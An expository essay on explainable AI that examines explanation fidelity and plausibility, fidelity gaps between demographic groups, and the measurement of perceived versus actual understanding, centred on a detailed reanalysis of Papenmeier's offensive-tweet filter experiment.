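Soundness and completeness both describe how an explanation relates to the classifier. Plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how convincing an explanation is to people, is a separate matter. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false reason for it. Because the judge takes the reason to be the program's own, they suggest this may be the worst case. Crossing the two properties gives four combinations:

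| | Looks sensible | Looks odd |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "idiot" highlighted, for a filter that reacts to insults | "@" highlighted, for a filter that reacts to "@" |
| **Untrue** | "idiot" highlighted, for a filter that reacts to "@" | "off" and "my" highlighted at random |

Papenmeier and colleagues compared faithful with random highlights for an accurate filter. The faithful highlights were mostly true and sensible, and the random ones mostly untrue and odd, so any difference in how well users felt they understood could come from either how true the highlights were or how sensible they looked. The two kinds also overlap, because a random highlight sometimes looks sensible by luck. If a tweet of 14 words contains one insult, four randomly chosen words will include it 29% of the time.

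The filter trained on swapped labels gives explanations that are true but odd, such as "idiot" highlighted as the reason for the label "not offensive". But the label itself is absurd, so a user's confusion might come from the label rather than the explanation. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for a program that detects fake reviews, reports that users may find faithful explanations opaque or arbitrary. Other researchers have tested explanations that look sensible but are untrue.

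Fidelity can change how well people feel they understand a classifier only through something they can see, such as odd-looking words or a pattern that breaks down over many messages. To isolate the effect of truth, researchers would have to keep the appearance constant. For example, they could show two groups "@tom you idiot" with "idiot" highlighted, where the first group's filter reacts to insults and the second group's reacts to "@". The highlight would be accurate only for the first group, but both groups would see identical screens, so its accuracy could not affect how well they felt they understood the filter.

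### Lower fidelity for some groups of people

An explanation may be accurate for most people but inaccurate for a particular group. Suppose a surrogate tree matches the filter on 95% of 9,000 messages in standard English, but on only 60% of 1,000 messages in a dialect. Its overall fidelity is 91.5%. A moderator who handles mainly dialect messages can't tell from this figure that the tree is much less accurate for those messages.

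Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, compared the fidelity of explanations between groups in four datasets, on income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each. All the LIME explanations had an overall fidelity above 85%. But for the neural network trained on bar exam results, the racial group with the lowest fidelity was 21.4 percentage points below the average. For the one trained on income, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women. In the intensive care and reoffending data, LIME's fidelity never differed by more than 2.4 points between groups. With global surrogates, fidelity for one racial group was up to 13.5 points below the average.

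The group that gets the worst explanations can be the majority. In the income data, explanations for one sex scored 20.6 points below those for the other but only 6.9 points below the overall average, so that sex must have made up about two-thirds of the people.

SHAP had no gaps in fidelity between groups when it used all the features, because its values always add up to the classifier's output. This guarantees that the explanation's labels match the classifier's for every group, but it doesn't show that the individual values are good reasons. When Balagopalan and colleagues restricted SHAP and LIME to fewer features, as developers often do to make explanations readable, the gaps grew.

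Gaps like these can also hide discrimination. Define a classifier's disparity as its average output for group A minus its average output for group B, and an explanation's error as its output minus the classifier's. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

explanation's disparity − classifier's disparity = average error for A − average error for B

If a filter labels 30% of group A's messages offensive and 10% of group B's, its disparity is 20 points. Suppose a surrogate labels 20% of group A's messages offensive, which is 10 points too low, and 15% of group B's, which is 5 points too high. Its disparity is only 5 points, so a user who studies it will think the filter is much fairer than it is.

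The effect on users is less certain. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who relies on predictions about law school applicants that come with explanations. They estimated that unequal fidelity could cause over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants, but they took their assumptions about human behaviour from experiments on a different task.

### Is every simplification a falsehood?

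Rudin thinks that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the classifier 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong can't rely on it in any case. She would call such explanations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, and would replace the black box with a readable model for important decisions.

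Philosophers of science reply that scientists learn much from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law assumes that gas molecules never interact. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that this false assumption is useful because it keeps the law simple and shows that the interactions hardly matter under ordinary conditions. He thinks LIME works the same way. When it greys out everything in a photograph except the cat's face, it falsely represents the greyed-out parts as having no influence, and so shows the user that they made no important difference.

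Fleisher admits that anyone can invent a simple, false model, so simplicity alone proves little. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks what separates a good simplification from a deceptive one. Her example of a bad simplification is a pollution model from the Dutch health institute RIVM. The model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 km to save computation, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the 5 km assumption was later dropped.

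Sullivan adopts the philosopher Michael Strevens's standard that a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the result. A surrogate tree can ignore commas if they never change the filter's label, but it can't ignore self-mockery. One way to test this is to remove every combination of the features the explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the decision never changes. This is stricter than label agreement, which removes them all at once. In the nine-word message, highlighting three offensive words passes the label agreement check, but deleting only the other three offensive words leaves a tie, so the filter no longer labels the message offensive. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied the stricter test. She concludes that LIME and SHAP often fall short of the standard, so her defence of simplification in principle doesn't extend to the methods most people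 use.

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes that a surrogate should reproduce every output observed so far, with no guarantee about new inputs. This would rule out the 10% of known errors that worry Rudin, but a surrogate could still produce the right outputs from the wrong features, which is her other complaint.

Both sides can agree that a simplified explanation is safer when its readers know where it fails. Physicists know that the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressure. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that people who receive a simplified model need the same kind of knowledge, and that without it the model is at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also defends imperfect explanations, provided users stay aware of how those explanations depart from the truth.

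Ordinary users often don't meet that condition. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a program that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. When asked for something an explanation didn't contain, participants often made up an answer from their own assumptions about how the explanation worked, without realising it. Giving them more explanations did not reliably correct this. The researchers then built a chatbot that told users when an explanation couldn't support a conclusion, and supplied another explanation that answered the question. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot made users significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions.

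## How do researchers tell feeling that one understands from understanding?

Xuan and colleagues' participants filled gaps in the explanations with their own assumptions, so they could honestly have said that they understood the program. Researchers therefore distinguish perceived understanding from actual understanding. Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand a classifier, usually on a rating scale. Actual understanding is how well they do on a test about the classifier, such as predicting its outputs.

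Researchers often collect only people's ratings of their own understanding, which are easy to collect. In *Trust in automated decision making*, the master's thesis that describes the study of offensive-message filters in full, Papenmeier (2019) notes that no expert has to check the answers. Her study measured how well people felt they understood the filters, but did not test whether they were right.

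### What the questionnaires ask

The wording of the ratings differs a lot between studies. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested explanations of a program that made university admissions decisions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, explained two neural networks, one that judged film reviews and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, gave people surrogate trees for a program that predicted where wines came from.

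| Study | What people rated | Lowest and highest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Papenmeier | Confidence in understanding the decision on a single tweet, the reason for it, and the important factors | 1 "not confident that I understand", 5 "totally confident that I understand" |
| Cheng and colleagues | "I understand the admission algorithm" | 1 "Strongly disagree", 7 "Strongly agree" |
| Hase and Bansal | "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" | 1 to 7 |
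| Chromik and colleagues | Their own level of understanding | 1 can name the features and what the program predicts, 7 knows how much each feature value matters and how values interact |
| Zhang and colleagues | "How well do you understand the AI's categorisation?" and six other questions | 1 "not at all", 9 "extremely" |

Papenmeier averaged each person's three answers, about the decision, the reason and the factors, which hides what that person felt unsure about. Someone who saw the filter's labels without any highlights might answer 5 for the decision and 2 for each of the others, and so get the same average as someone who answered 3 to all three. The question about the decision is also ambiguous. A participant who took it literally would answer 5, because anyone can see that the filter labelled a tweet "offensive", but one who found the label absurd might answer 1.

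Chromik and colleagues adapted their scale from the experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth. They defined levels 1, 4 and 7 for participants. Level 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features, so two people who chose it were claiming roughly the same thing. But level 1 includes some knowledge of the program, so it doesn't correspond to a 1 on Papenmeier's scale.

Zhang and colleagues adapted a checklist by Hoffman and colleagues, which has seven yes-or-no statements about whether an explanation is good, by using nine-point ratings instead. Participants rated how well they understood the program, how well they could now predict its outputs, and how helpful, satisfactory, accurate, complete and detailed the tree was. The researchers averaged the seven ratings into one understandability score, so a participant who thought the tree was very detailed got a higher score even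 if they didn't feel they understood the program any better.

### What the tests ask

In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the classifier's output. Chromik and colleagues showed people six loan requests and asked which of five ranges, from 0–20% to 81–100%, the predicted risk of default would fall into. They also asked people to pick the request with the highest predicted risk from a set of three, and the lowest from another set.

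In other tests, people predict how changing the input would affect the classifier's decision. Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether an applicant would gain more from a higher verbal score or a higher quantitative score on an entrance exam. Hase and Bansal used what they call counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input and its label, then predict the label for an edited version. For example, their network labelled this review positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." It labelled the edited version negative: "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." One explanation gave "bittersweet" as sufficient for the positive label, but the edited version doesn't contain that word, so the explanation doesn't help predict its label. Across all explanation types, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

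People can also try to find the classifier's errors. They see its decision and choose whether to accept or overrule it, as a moderator would.

| Test | Example | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation, two labels | Will the filter label this message "offensive"? | 50% |
| Forward simulation, five ranges | What risk will the program predict for this loan? | 20% |
| Choosing the extreme case | Which of these three loans has the highest predicted risk? | 33% |
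| Effect of a change | Will raising this value increase, decrease or not affect the chance of admission? | 33% |
| Finding errors | Is this decision wrong? | Depends on how often the person says yes |

On Chromik and colleagues' eight questions, guessing gets 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 ≈ 1.87 right on average. They also measured how many ranges each answer was from the correct one. This gives credit for near misses, but people can also score better by answering cautiously, without knowing more. Random guesses are 1.7 ranges off on average, while someone who always chose the middle range would be only 1.5 off. That person would get all six forward simulation questions wrong, because none of the correct answers was in the middle range.

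Counting the errors a person finds is misleading by itself, because someone who overrules every decision finds them all. If the classifier is wrong in 6 of 24 cases, that person also throws out 18 correct decisions. A fairer score is

error-finding score = share of wrong decisions overruled − share of correct decisions overruled

A person who overrules decisions at random scores about 0, however often they do it, and a perfect judge scores 1.

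### Passing without understanding the classifier

People can do well on forward simulation just by being good at the classifier's task. Papenmeier's most accurate filter labelled 97% of the test tweets correctly, so someone who had never seen it work could predict nearly all its labels by judging whether each tweet was offensive. This strategy would fail for the filter trained on swapped labels, which was right only 3% of the time. But anyone who noticed the reversal could give the opposite answer and predict about 97% of that filter's labels, without knowing which words affected them.

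Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a test with this weakness. Their 183 participants looked at 24 plates of food and predicted whether a simulated AI would judge the share of fat to be above a given level. The researchers told them the true fat content so that knowledge of nutrition wouldn't matter. The AI judged 18 of the plates correctly, so anyone who ignored the explanations and copied the true answer would have scored 75%. In Zhang and colleagues' wine experiment, participants learned that the program was nearly perfect and got feedback on their own answers, so learning to predict the program was practically the same task as learning to classify wines.

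Hase and Bansal dealt with this by choosing test items so that the classifier got half of them right, which means someone who always gives the true label scores 50%. Cheng and colleagues instead hid the names of some of the applicants' attributes. Most people would guess that better grades help an applicant, but they have no such expectation about raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to 70. However, some participants said that the unnamed attributes made them trust the program less.

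An explanation can also give away the answer to a test question. LIME displays the output it predicts, so a person who sees a LIME explanation for the test item can just read the answer. According to Hase and Bansal, three earlier studies tested people on the same items they had explained. In Hase and Bansal's own forward test, people first studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its labels for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the labels for the same new inputs again. The change in their score measures what the explanations added, though some people said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

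*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies a similar before-and-after test to explanations that language models give of their own answers. Both people and other language models make the predictions. Using language models is cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that they can predict without relying on the explanations, as people can when they use their knowledge of the task.

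Even a well-balanced test may not show whether a person knows what the classifier bases its decisions on. If a user thinks the filter reacts to insults when it actually reacts to "@", the test can reveal the mistake only if it includes messages that contain one without the other.

### Comparing a rating with a test score

Suppose someone rates their understanding of the loan program at 5 out of 7 and then gets 4 of the 8 questions right. Subtracting 4 from 5 means nothing, because the numbers are in different units. One can convert both to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 on the test is the chance level:

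rescaled rating = (5 − 1) / (7 − 1) = 0.67

rescaled test score = (4 − 1.87) / (8 − 1.87) = 0.35

The difference of 0.32 does not necessarily show overconfidence, since easier questions would have raised the test score and shrunk the difference even though the person knew no more about the program. Rescaling makes the two ranges match, but there is no reason to think that a person who gives a rating of 5 is claiming two-thirds of the understanding that a perfect test score would demonstrate.

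It is better to ask for a judgment in the units of the test. Researchers could ask people how many of the eight questions they expect to get right, or how likely each answer is to be correct:

overconfidence = average stated probability of being right − share of answers that are right

Someone who gives each answer a 70% chance of being right and gets half of them right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. This measure needs no separate correction for guessing, because a person who knows they are guessing among five options should report 20% confidence.

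Comparing average confidence with average accuracy can still miss misplaced confidence. Suppose a person is 80% sure of each of four answers that turn out wrong and 20% sure of each of four that turn out right. Their average confidence and their score are both 50%, so their measured overconfidence is zero, even though they were more confident in their wrong answers. Researchers should also check whether people are more confident when they are right.

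Chromik and colleagues had participants rate their confidence for each question on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". The ratings can show whether confidence was higher for correct answers, but not by how many percentage points people were overconfident, because "very confident" doesn't stand for a particular probability. Confidence in an answer is also narrower than perceived understanding. A moderator may be sure that the filter will flag a message and still say they don't know why.

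Researchers can compare groups to see whether people given one kind of explanation rate their understanding higher than people given another, but score no better on a test. This works even though ratings and test scores are in different units. Researchers can also check whether the people who give higher ratings score higher.

### Studies that measured both

Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned 199 people to five groups. The control group saw only a list of the attributes the admissions program considered. The other four groups each used a different interface, which was either "white-box" or "black-box" and either interactive or static. The white-box interfaces showed the program's actual calculation in a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, while the black-box ones showed only the applicant's details and the decision. Users of the interactive interfaces could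 change the details and watch the decision change, while users of the static ones browsed fixed examples. Everyone rated their understanding and answered 12 test questions, with a bonus for correct answers.

| Interface | Test score compared with control | Rating compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, interactive | +2.87 | +0.69 |
| Black-box, interactive | +2.31 | +0.64 |
| White-box, static | +1.34 | +0.30 (not significant) |
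| Black-box, static | +0.55 (not significant) | +0.28 (not significant) |

The control group averaged 4.63 correct answers. Guessing would get about four and a half right if every question about which change is better had two options, as the published example does. So these people may have known almost nothing about how the program weighed the attributes, yet they rated their understanding at an average of 4.70 out of 7, above the middle of the scale.

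Experimenting with the program raised both test scores and ratings. Cheng and colleagues concluded that a chart of the program's workings raised scores but not ratings, perhaps because it made people aware of how complicated the program was. Ratings were almost the same with and without the chart. But this finding is weaker than the one about interaction, because the chart raised scores by less than one question in either version, and the standard errors in the comparisons with the control group were about 0.45.

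Test scores and self-ratings also varied with different personal characteristics. People with a bachelor's degree answered about one more question correctly but didn't rate their understanding higher. People who said they were familiar with computer applications and programming rated their understanding higher but did no better on the test. Familiarity with technology seems to have made people feel more at ease with the program without helping them predict it.

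Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted 63% of the network's labels for film reviews and 71% for the income data. LIME raised the score for the income data by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9. No other kind of explanation clearly improved scores on either dataset when the researchers pooled the forward and counterfactual tests. Participants gave some of their highest ratings to a combination of four kinds of explanation, but it improved scores by 4 points for reviews and 0.3 points for incomes, and neither gain was statistically significant.

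The researchers also checked whether people who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict the label of the edited input correctly. For film reviews, the chance of a correct answer differed by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points at a rating of 5 compared with a rating of 4. For incomes, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. So they found no evidence that ratings predict understanding, but they couldn't rule it out. A gain of 5 points per step would add up to roughly 30 points between the lowest and highest ratings, which would make ratings quite informative.

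Buçinca and colleagues questioned whether prediction tests reflect how well people do in practice. Predicting the AI's output forces people to study the explanations, but someone with a decision to make can skip them. In a second experiment, participants decided for themselves whether each plate was above the fat level, with the AI's recommendation available. The explanations either showed four plates that the AI considered similar or listed the ingredients it had recognised. People who predicted the AI's output preferred and trusted the similar plates more, while people who made their own decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more. However, the people making their own decisions recognised the AI's errors better when they saw the similar plates. These results concern trust and preference, so they are only indirect evidence about perceived understanding.

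In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) measured both how understandable people rated an AI and how well they performed with it. They asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to identify false news with the help of a simulated AI, using explanations written by people. Explanations raised the ratings of understandability, usefulness and trust. Written explanations also helped the crowdworkers identify false news, but not the journalists. However, explanations could lead crowdworkers to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. People can therefore find a system more understandable while becoming worse at noticing its errors. But the task mainly tests how well person and AI perform together, and a person can improve at it simply by following a good recommendation.

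### What else a rating might reflect

A person may say they don't understand a classifier when they mean they disagree with it. Hase and Bansal told participants to rate each explanation on whether it gave the reasons for the output, regardless of whether the output was correct. Average ratings were still higher when the network was right than when it was wrong, at 4.44 versus 4.12 for film reviews and 5.09 versus 4.64 for incomes. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both were in the direction one would expect if people marked explanations down for wrong answers. Papenmeier's questions did not include such an instruction, and her filters differed widely in accuracy.

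Ratings may also reflect a general impression of the system. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the seven ratings of understandability were closely correlated, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how consistent a set of answers is) between 0.91 and 0.95 out of 1. Researchers often cite such consistency to justify averaging the ratings, but people who liked the tree and gave it high marks for everything would produce the same pattern.

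Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, found a similar pattern when 418 people in the UK evaluated a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs. For each of 15 cases, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The three ratings correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.93, even though the researchers offered a bonus for good estimates of accuracy. Ventura and colleagues suggest that people may not reliably tell these concepts apart without guidance. Participants may also have told them apart and trusted the predictions they thought were accurate.

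The researchers measured self-rated understanding separately from those three ratings, using a four-item scale. It averaged 5.65 out of 7 after the introduction to the program and 5.62 after the 15 cases. People may have learned most of what they could from the introduction, or they may have formed an early impression that the cases did little to change. Ratings alone, without a test of actual understanding, are not enough to tell which happened.

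In Papenmeier's study, some people saw faithful highlights and others saw random ones for the same filter, so a difference in their ratings can't come from the filter's accuracy. But people put off by odd highlights may have rated everything low, including their own understanding.

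## Does a random explanation make people feel they understand less than a faithful one?

In Papenmeier's experiment, when the filter was right about three-quarters of the time, people who saw random highlights clearly felt they understood it less than people who saw faithful ones. When the filter was almost always right or almost always wrong, the ratings with random and faithful highlights were too close to tell apart. People who saw no highlights felt they understood the filter about as well as people who saw faithful ones, or better.

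Papenmeier and colleagues focus on trust in their paper on the experiment. They report the understanding ratings to only one decimal place and give no significance tests for them, so most of the evidence on perceived understanding comes from Papenmeier's thesis.

### Fifteen tweets, judged twice

Participants played the role of social media administrator for a youth television channel with viewers aged 15 to 20. They read the channel's rules, which banned hateful, pornographic and vulgar language and included a warning that a text could be offensive without containing an offensive word. Then they labelled 15 tweets as "offensive" or "not offensive" without help.

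Participants next learned that the software team had built a system to detect offensive tweets, and they labelled 15 "very similar" tweets with the system's decision on the screen. These were the same 15 tweets in a new order. Papenmeier called them similar so that people wouldn't feel bound to repeat their first answers. She needed the repetition to measure trust, by counting how often people changed a label to agree with the system. But the repetition may also have affected how well they felt they understood the system. They had already judged each tweet before seeing the system's label, so any disagreement was easy to notice. A working moderator who sees the system's label first might notice fewer disagreements.

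After the second round, participants rated their understanding, then answered questions about trust and about themselves. Each person used only one filter with one kind of highlighting (faithful, random or none), which made nine groups. The screen showed the filter's label in red or green and coloured the highlighted words to match, so random highlights looked just like faithful ones.

Papenmeier recruited 327 people, most of them through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They received £1.40 for about 12 minutes. She excluded anyone who didn't finish or who failed an attention check (an instruction among the trust questions to tick "strongly disagree"). According to the text, this removed 41 people and left 286, but the group sizes in her tables add up to 287. The number of tweets also differs between the paper (4,324) and the thesis (8,324). The test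 set of 1,665 tweets should be a fifth of the total, which matches the larger number, so the figure in the paper is probably a misprint.

### Three filters and their highlights

Papenmeier used a very good filter that was right on 97% of the test tweets, a very bad one that was right on 3%, and one that was right on 76%, an accuracy that companies might see in practice. She ruled out a filter that assigns labels at random, because nobody could truthfully explain its decisions.

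Participants saw each filter's accuracy through the mistakes it made on their 15 tweets. The 97% filter made at most one mistake, and 44% of the people who used it saw none. The 76% filter made three or four, and the 3% filter got at most one tweet right.

Papenmeier used L2X to choose the faithful highlights for the 97% and 3% filters. For the 76% filter, which only tallies words for and against "offensive", she picked four words at random from those that counted toward the filter's label. Given only those words, the filter must give the same label, so its perfect label agreement follows from how she made the highlights and isn't a finding. For the random highlights, she picked four words at random from the whole tweet.

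She measured label agreement on the full test set and again on the 150 tweets in the study, which she had divided into ten sets of 15:

| Filter's accuracy | Faithful, test set | Random, test set | Faithful, study tweets | Random, study tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 76% | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Random highlights lowered people's ratings for the 76% filter in particular, but a difference in fidelity does not seem to explain why. People using the 97% and 76% filters saw random highlights of about the same fidelity. Weighting each set of tweets by the number of people in the random group who saw it gives an agreement of 0.68 for the 97% filter, 0.67 for the 76% filter and 0.75 for the 3% filter. Without weighting, random highlights were less faithful to the 76% filter than to the other two, but some sets of tweets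 had many more readers than others.

Random highlights sometimes fall on the right words. One set reproduced the 97% filter's label for 14 of the 15 tweets, while two other sets did so for only 8. Papenmeier kept the lucky highlights because the selection would not have been random without them. Some people in the random groups therefore saw fairly good highlights, which would tend to shrink the differences between groups.

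The two filters probably differed in how sensible their highlights looked. A single word chosen by L2X was enough to reproduce the 97% filter's label for 97% of the test tweets, so its faithful highlights probably included the telling insult in most offensive tweets. The 76% filter gives an insult no more weight than any other word that counts toward the same label. Suppose a tweet has 14 different words, nine of which count toward "offensive", and one of those nine is an insult. A faithful highlight of four words includes the insult 44% of the time, against 29% for a random one. Faithful and random highlights may therefore have looked more alike for the 76% filter than for the 97% filter. If people just preferred sensible-looking highlights, the 97% filter should have produced the larger difference in ratings.

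### The ratings

The table gives the average rating of perceived understanding, from 1 to 5, with the number of people in brackets:

| Filter's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.94 (30) | 3.73 (32) | 4.15 (34) |
| 76% | 3.82 (33) | 2.94 (30) | 3.70 (30) |
| 3% | 2.47 (38) | 2.50 (30) | 2.94 (30) |

A difference in averages means more when people within a group give similar ratings. The usual effect size takes this into account:

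effect size = (average with faithful highlights − average with random highlights) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread of ratings within the two groups. Papenmeier reported differences between averages but no effect sizes, so the figures below are calculated from her published means, standard deviations and group sizes:

| Filter's accuracy | Faithful minus random | Approximate 95% confidence interval | Effect size |
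|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 76% | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.3 | 0.98 |
| 3% | 0.0 | −0.6 to 0.5 | −0.03 |

An effect size of 0.98 is large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the faithful group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 75% of the time. With an effect size of 0.24, this would happen only 57% of the time.

The result for the 76% filter is unlikely to be due to chance from running many tests. Papenmeier compared each of the nine groups with every other, 36 comparisons in all, and doesn't mention any correction for this in the thesis. Even if the groups were all alike, about two of the 36 comparisons would be significant by chance at the 5% threshold. But an approximate test on the published means gives a p-value of about 0.0003 for faithful against random highlights, which is below the threshold of about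 0.0014 that comes from dividing 5% by 36. In the paper, Papenmeier and colleagues corrected their comparisons of trust, but they divided the threshold by nine, the number of groups, rather than by the number of pairs.

The evidence that fidelity matters *only* at medium accuracy is much weaker. With groups of about 30, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size is roughly 0.75 or more. The study could easily have missed an effect for the other two filters that was half as large as the one for the 76% filter. The gap between faithful and random highlights was 0.66 points larger for the 76% filter than for the 97% filter, but the confidence interval for this difference is about 0 to 1.3. Averaged over all three filters, faithful highlights scored 0.35 points higher than random ones, with an interval of about 0.1 to 0.6. The data are therefore also compatible with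 a modest effect of fidelity that varies less with accuracy than the table suggests.

The groups also judged different mixes of tweets, because the survey software assigned the ten sets at random and there were too few people for the sets to even out. For the 76% filter, 13 of the 33 people in the faithful group saw one of two sets that only 3 of the 30 people in the random group saw. If the filter's mistakes were easier to understand in those two sets, some of the difference in ratings came from the tweets. Papenmeier matched the sets on the share of offensive tweets, the filters' accuracy and the words that appeared in the highlights, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

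Random highlights also lowered trust in the 76% filter. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 2.63 with faithful highlights, 2.21 with random ones and 2.63 with none. The effect size for faithful against random highlights was about 0.85, nearly as large as the effect on understanding. People may have trusted the filter less because they felt they didn't understand it, or random highlights may have made a poor impression that lowered both ratings. The trust questionnaire can't separate these possibilities, partly because it included the statement "I was able to understand why things happened".

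### No highlights did as well as faithful ones

Faithful highlights, which show the words a filter used, didn't make people feel they understood it better. People who saw no highlights rated their understanding 0.2 points higher than those who saw faithful ones for the 97% filter, 0.1 points lower for the 76% filter and 0.5 points higher for the 3% filter. None of these differences is large compared with the uncertainty in groups this small.

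The questions may be part of the reason, since one of the three asked only about the decision, which everyone could see. People can also guess reasons from the tweet itself. Someone who reads a tweet full of slurs labeled "offensive" may feel confident about the important factors without having been shown any.

That confidence could easily be misplaced. Few people would guess that the 76% filter gives "my" as much weight as an insult if the two words fall on the same side. Yet people who saw its decisions without highlights rated their understanding at 3.70 out of 5, close to the 3.82 from people who saw faithful highlights. The study didn't test actual understanding, so we can't tell whether the people without highlights were overconfident. If they were, the 2.94 from people who saw random highlights may have been more accurate, even though those highlights gave them no information.

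Papenmeier based the three kinds of highlighting on the copying machine experiment, in which an empty reason worked as well as a real one for small favours. She expected faithful and random highlights to produce about equal trust, and both to produce more than no highlights. If random highlights worked like an empty reason, they should also have made people feel they understood the filter better than no highlights did. Instead, people felt they understood all three filters less with random highlights than with none, by 0.42 points for the 97% filter, 0.76 for the 76% filter and 0.44 for the 3% filter. Only the drop for the 76% filter would remain significant after correcting for 36 comparisons, but the average drop is 0.54 points, with a confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.8. So there is no sign that people accepted four highlighted words as an explanation regardless of which words they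 were.

People's behaviour differed a little from their questionnaire answers. Among those who saw the 97% filter make a mistake, 4 of the 14 with faithful highlights changed a correct label to match it, compared with 2 of 17 with random highlights and 1 of 23 with no highlights. These seven people are too few to support much of a conclusion, but Papenmeier suggests that people may have labelled tweets without much thought and started to reflect only when they reached the questionnaire. The copying machine effect was supposed to occur only in people who were not paying attention, so a questionnaire might not detect it. Any other rating of one's own understanding would also require some reflection.

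### A filter that is wrong nearly every time

The 3% filter has the same design as the 97% filter, but Papenmeier and colleagues trained it on swapped labels. The filters' accuracies on the test set were 2.88% and 97.12%, which add up to 100%. The researchers say that the two filters always give opposite labels and are therefore equally predictable.

People didn't feel they understood less with random highlights than with faithful ones. With faithful highlights, they rated their understanding at 3.94 for the 97% filter and 2.47 for the 3% filter. With no highlights, the ratings were 4.15 and 2.94. These gaps between the filters are larger than any that came from changing the highlights. People also rated how predictable the filters were, using items from the trust questionnaire such as "It's difficult to identify what the system will do next". The 97% filter averaged between 2.9 and 3.2,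 depending on the highlights, and the 3% filter between 1.9 and 2.1.

The low ratings may be accurate. A person could notice that the filter reversed nearly every label and still not know why anyone would build it. Two of the three questions about understanding asked about reasons and factors, and that person might reasonably give both a low rating. Ratings for the 3% filter also varied more, with standard deviations of 1.14 to 1.20, against 0.69 to 0.96 for the other two filters. Perhaps some people spotted the reversal and felt they understood the filter, while others were confused. Asking people to predict a few of the filter's decisions would have shown who had noticed the reversal.

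The discussion in Papenmeier's thesis misreports the result for the 3% filter. She writes that faithful highlights gave this filter a significantly higher understanding score than random highlights or none, but her table and results section show that they had the lowest average of all nine groups. She adds that it seems intuitive for people to feel more confident when they learn about the inner workings of a bad classifier, but her data don't show this.

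Faithful highlights may not have helped here because they looked so odd, with insults marked as reasons for the label "not offensive". Random highlights look odd in a different way, but not obviously worse.

### Were people's expectations disappointed?

Papenmeier explains the ratings by expectation mismatch, a term from earlier research on trust. People new to a filter know nothing about how it works, so they assume it reasons roughly as a person would. Wrong labels and highlighted words that no person would have picked conflict with that assumption. As people see more of these conflicts, they become less sure that they understand the filter.

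This fits the effect of accuracy well. Among people who saw no highlights, those who used the 97% filter saw an average of 0.7 mistakes and rated their understanding at 4.15. Those who used the 76% filter saw 3.4 mistakes and gave a rating of 3.70, and those who used the 3% filter saw 14.3 and gave 2.94. Ratings fell by about 0.16 points per additional mistake from the 97% filter to the 76% filter, and by about 0.07 from the 76% filter to the 3% filter. Early mistakes seem to lower ratings more, possibly because people are less surprised by a mistake when they have already seen several.

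The results for highlights are harder to fit to this account. A random highlight is equally meaningless next to a correct label and a wrong one, so in the simplest version of the account it should lower ratings by a similar amount for every filter. Compared with no highlights, it roughly did, since ratings fell by 0.42, 0.76 and 0.44 points and chance could explain the differences between these drops. But the effect of faithful highlights varied. Ratings were slightly higher with them than with no highlights for the 76% filter, and lower for the other two. Papenmeier suggests, when discussing trust, that people who see a filter make several mistakes may benefit from a hint about what went wrong. The 97% filter makes almost no mistakes to explain, and users of the 3% filter may find the hints as absurd as the labels.

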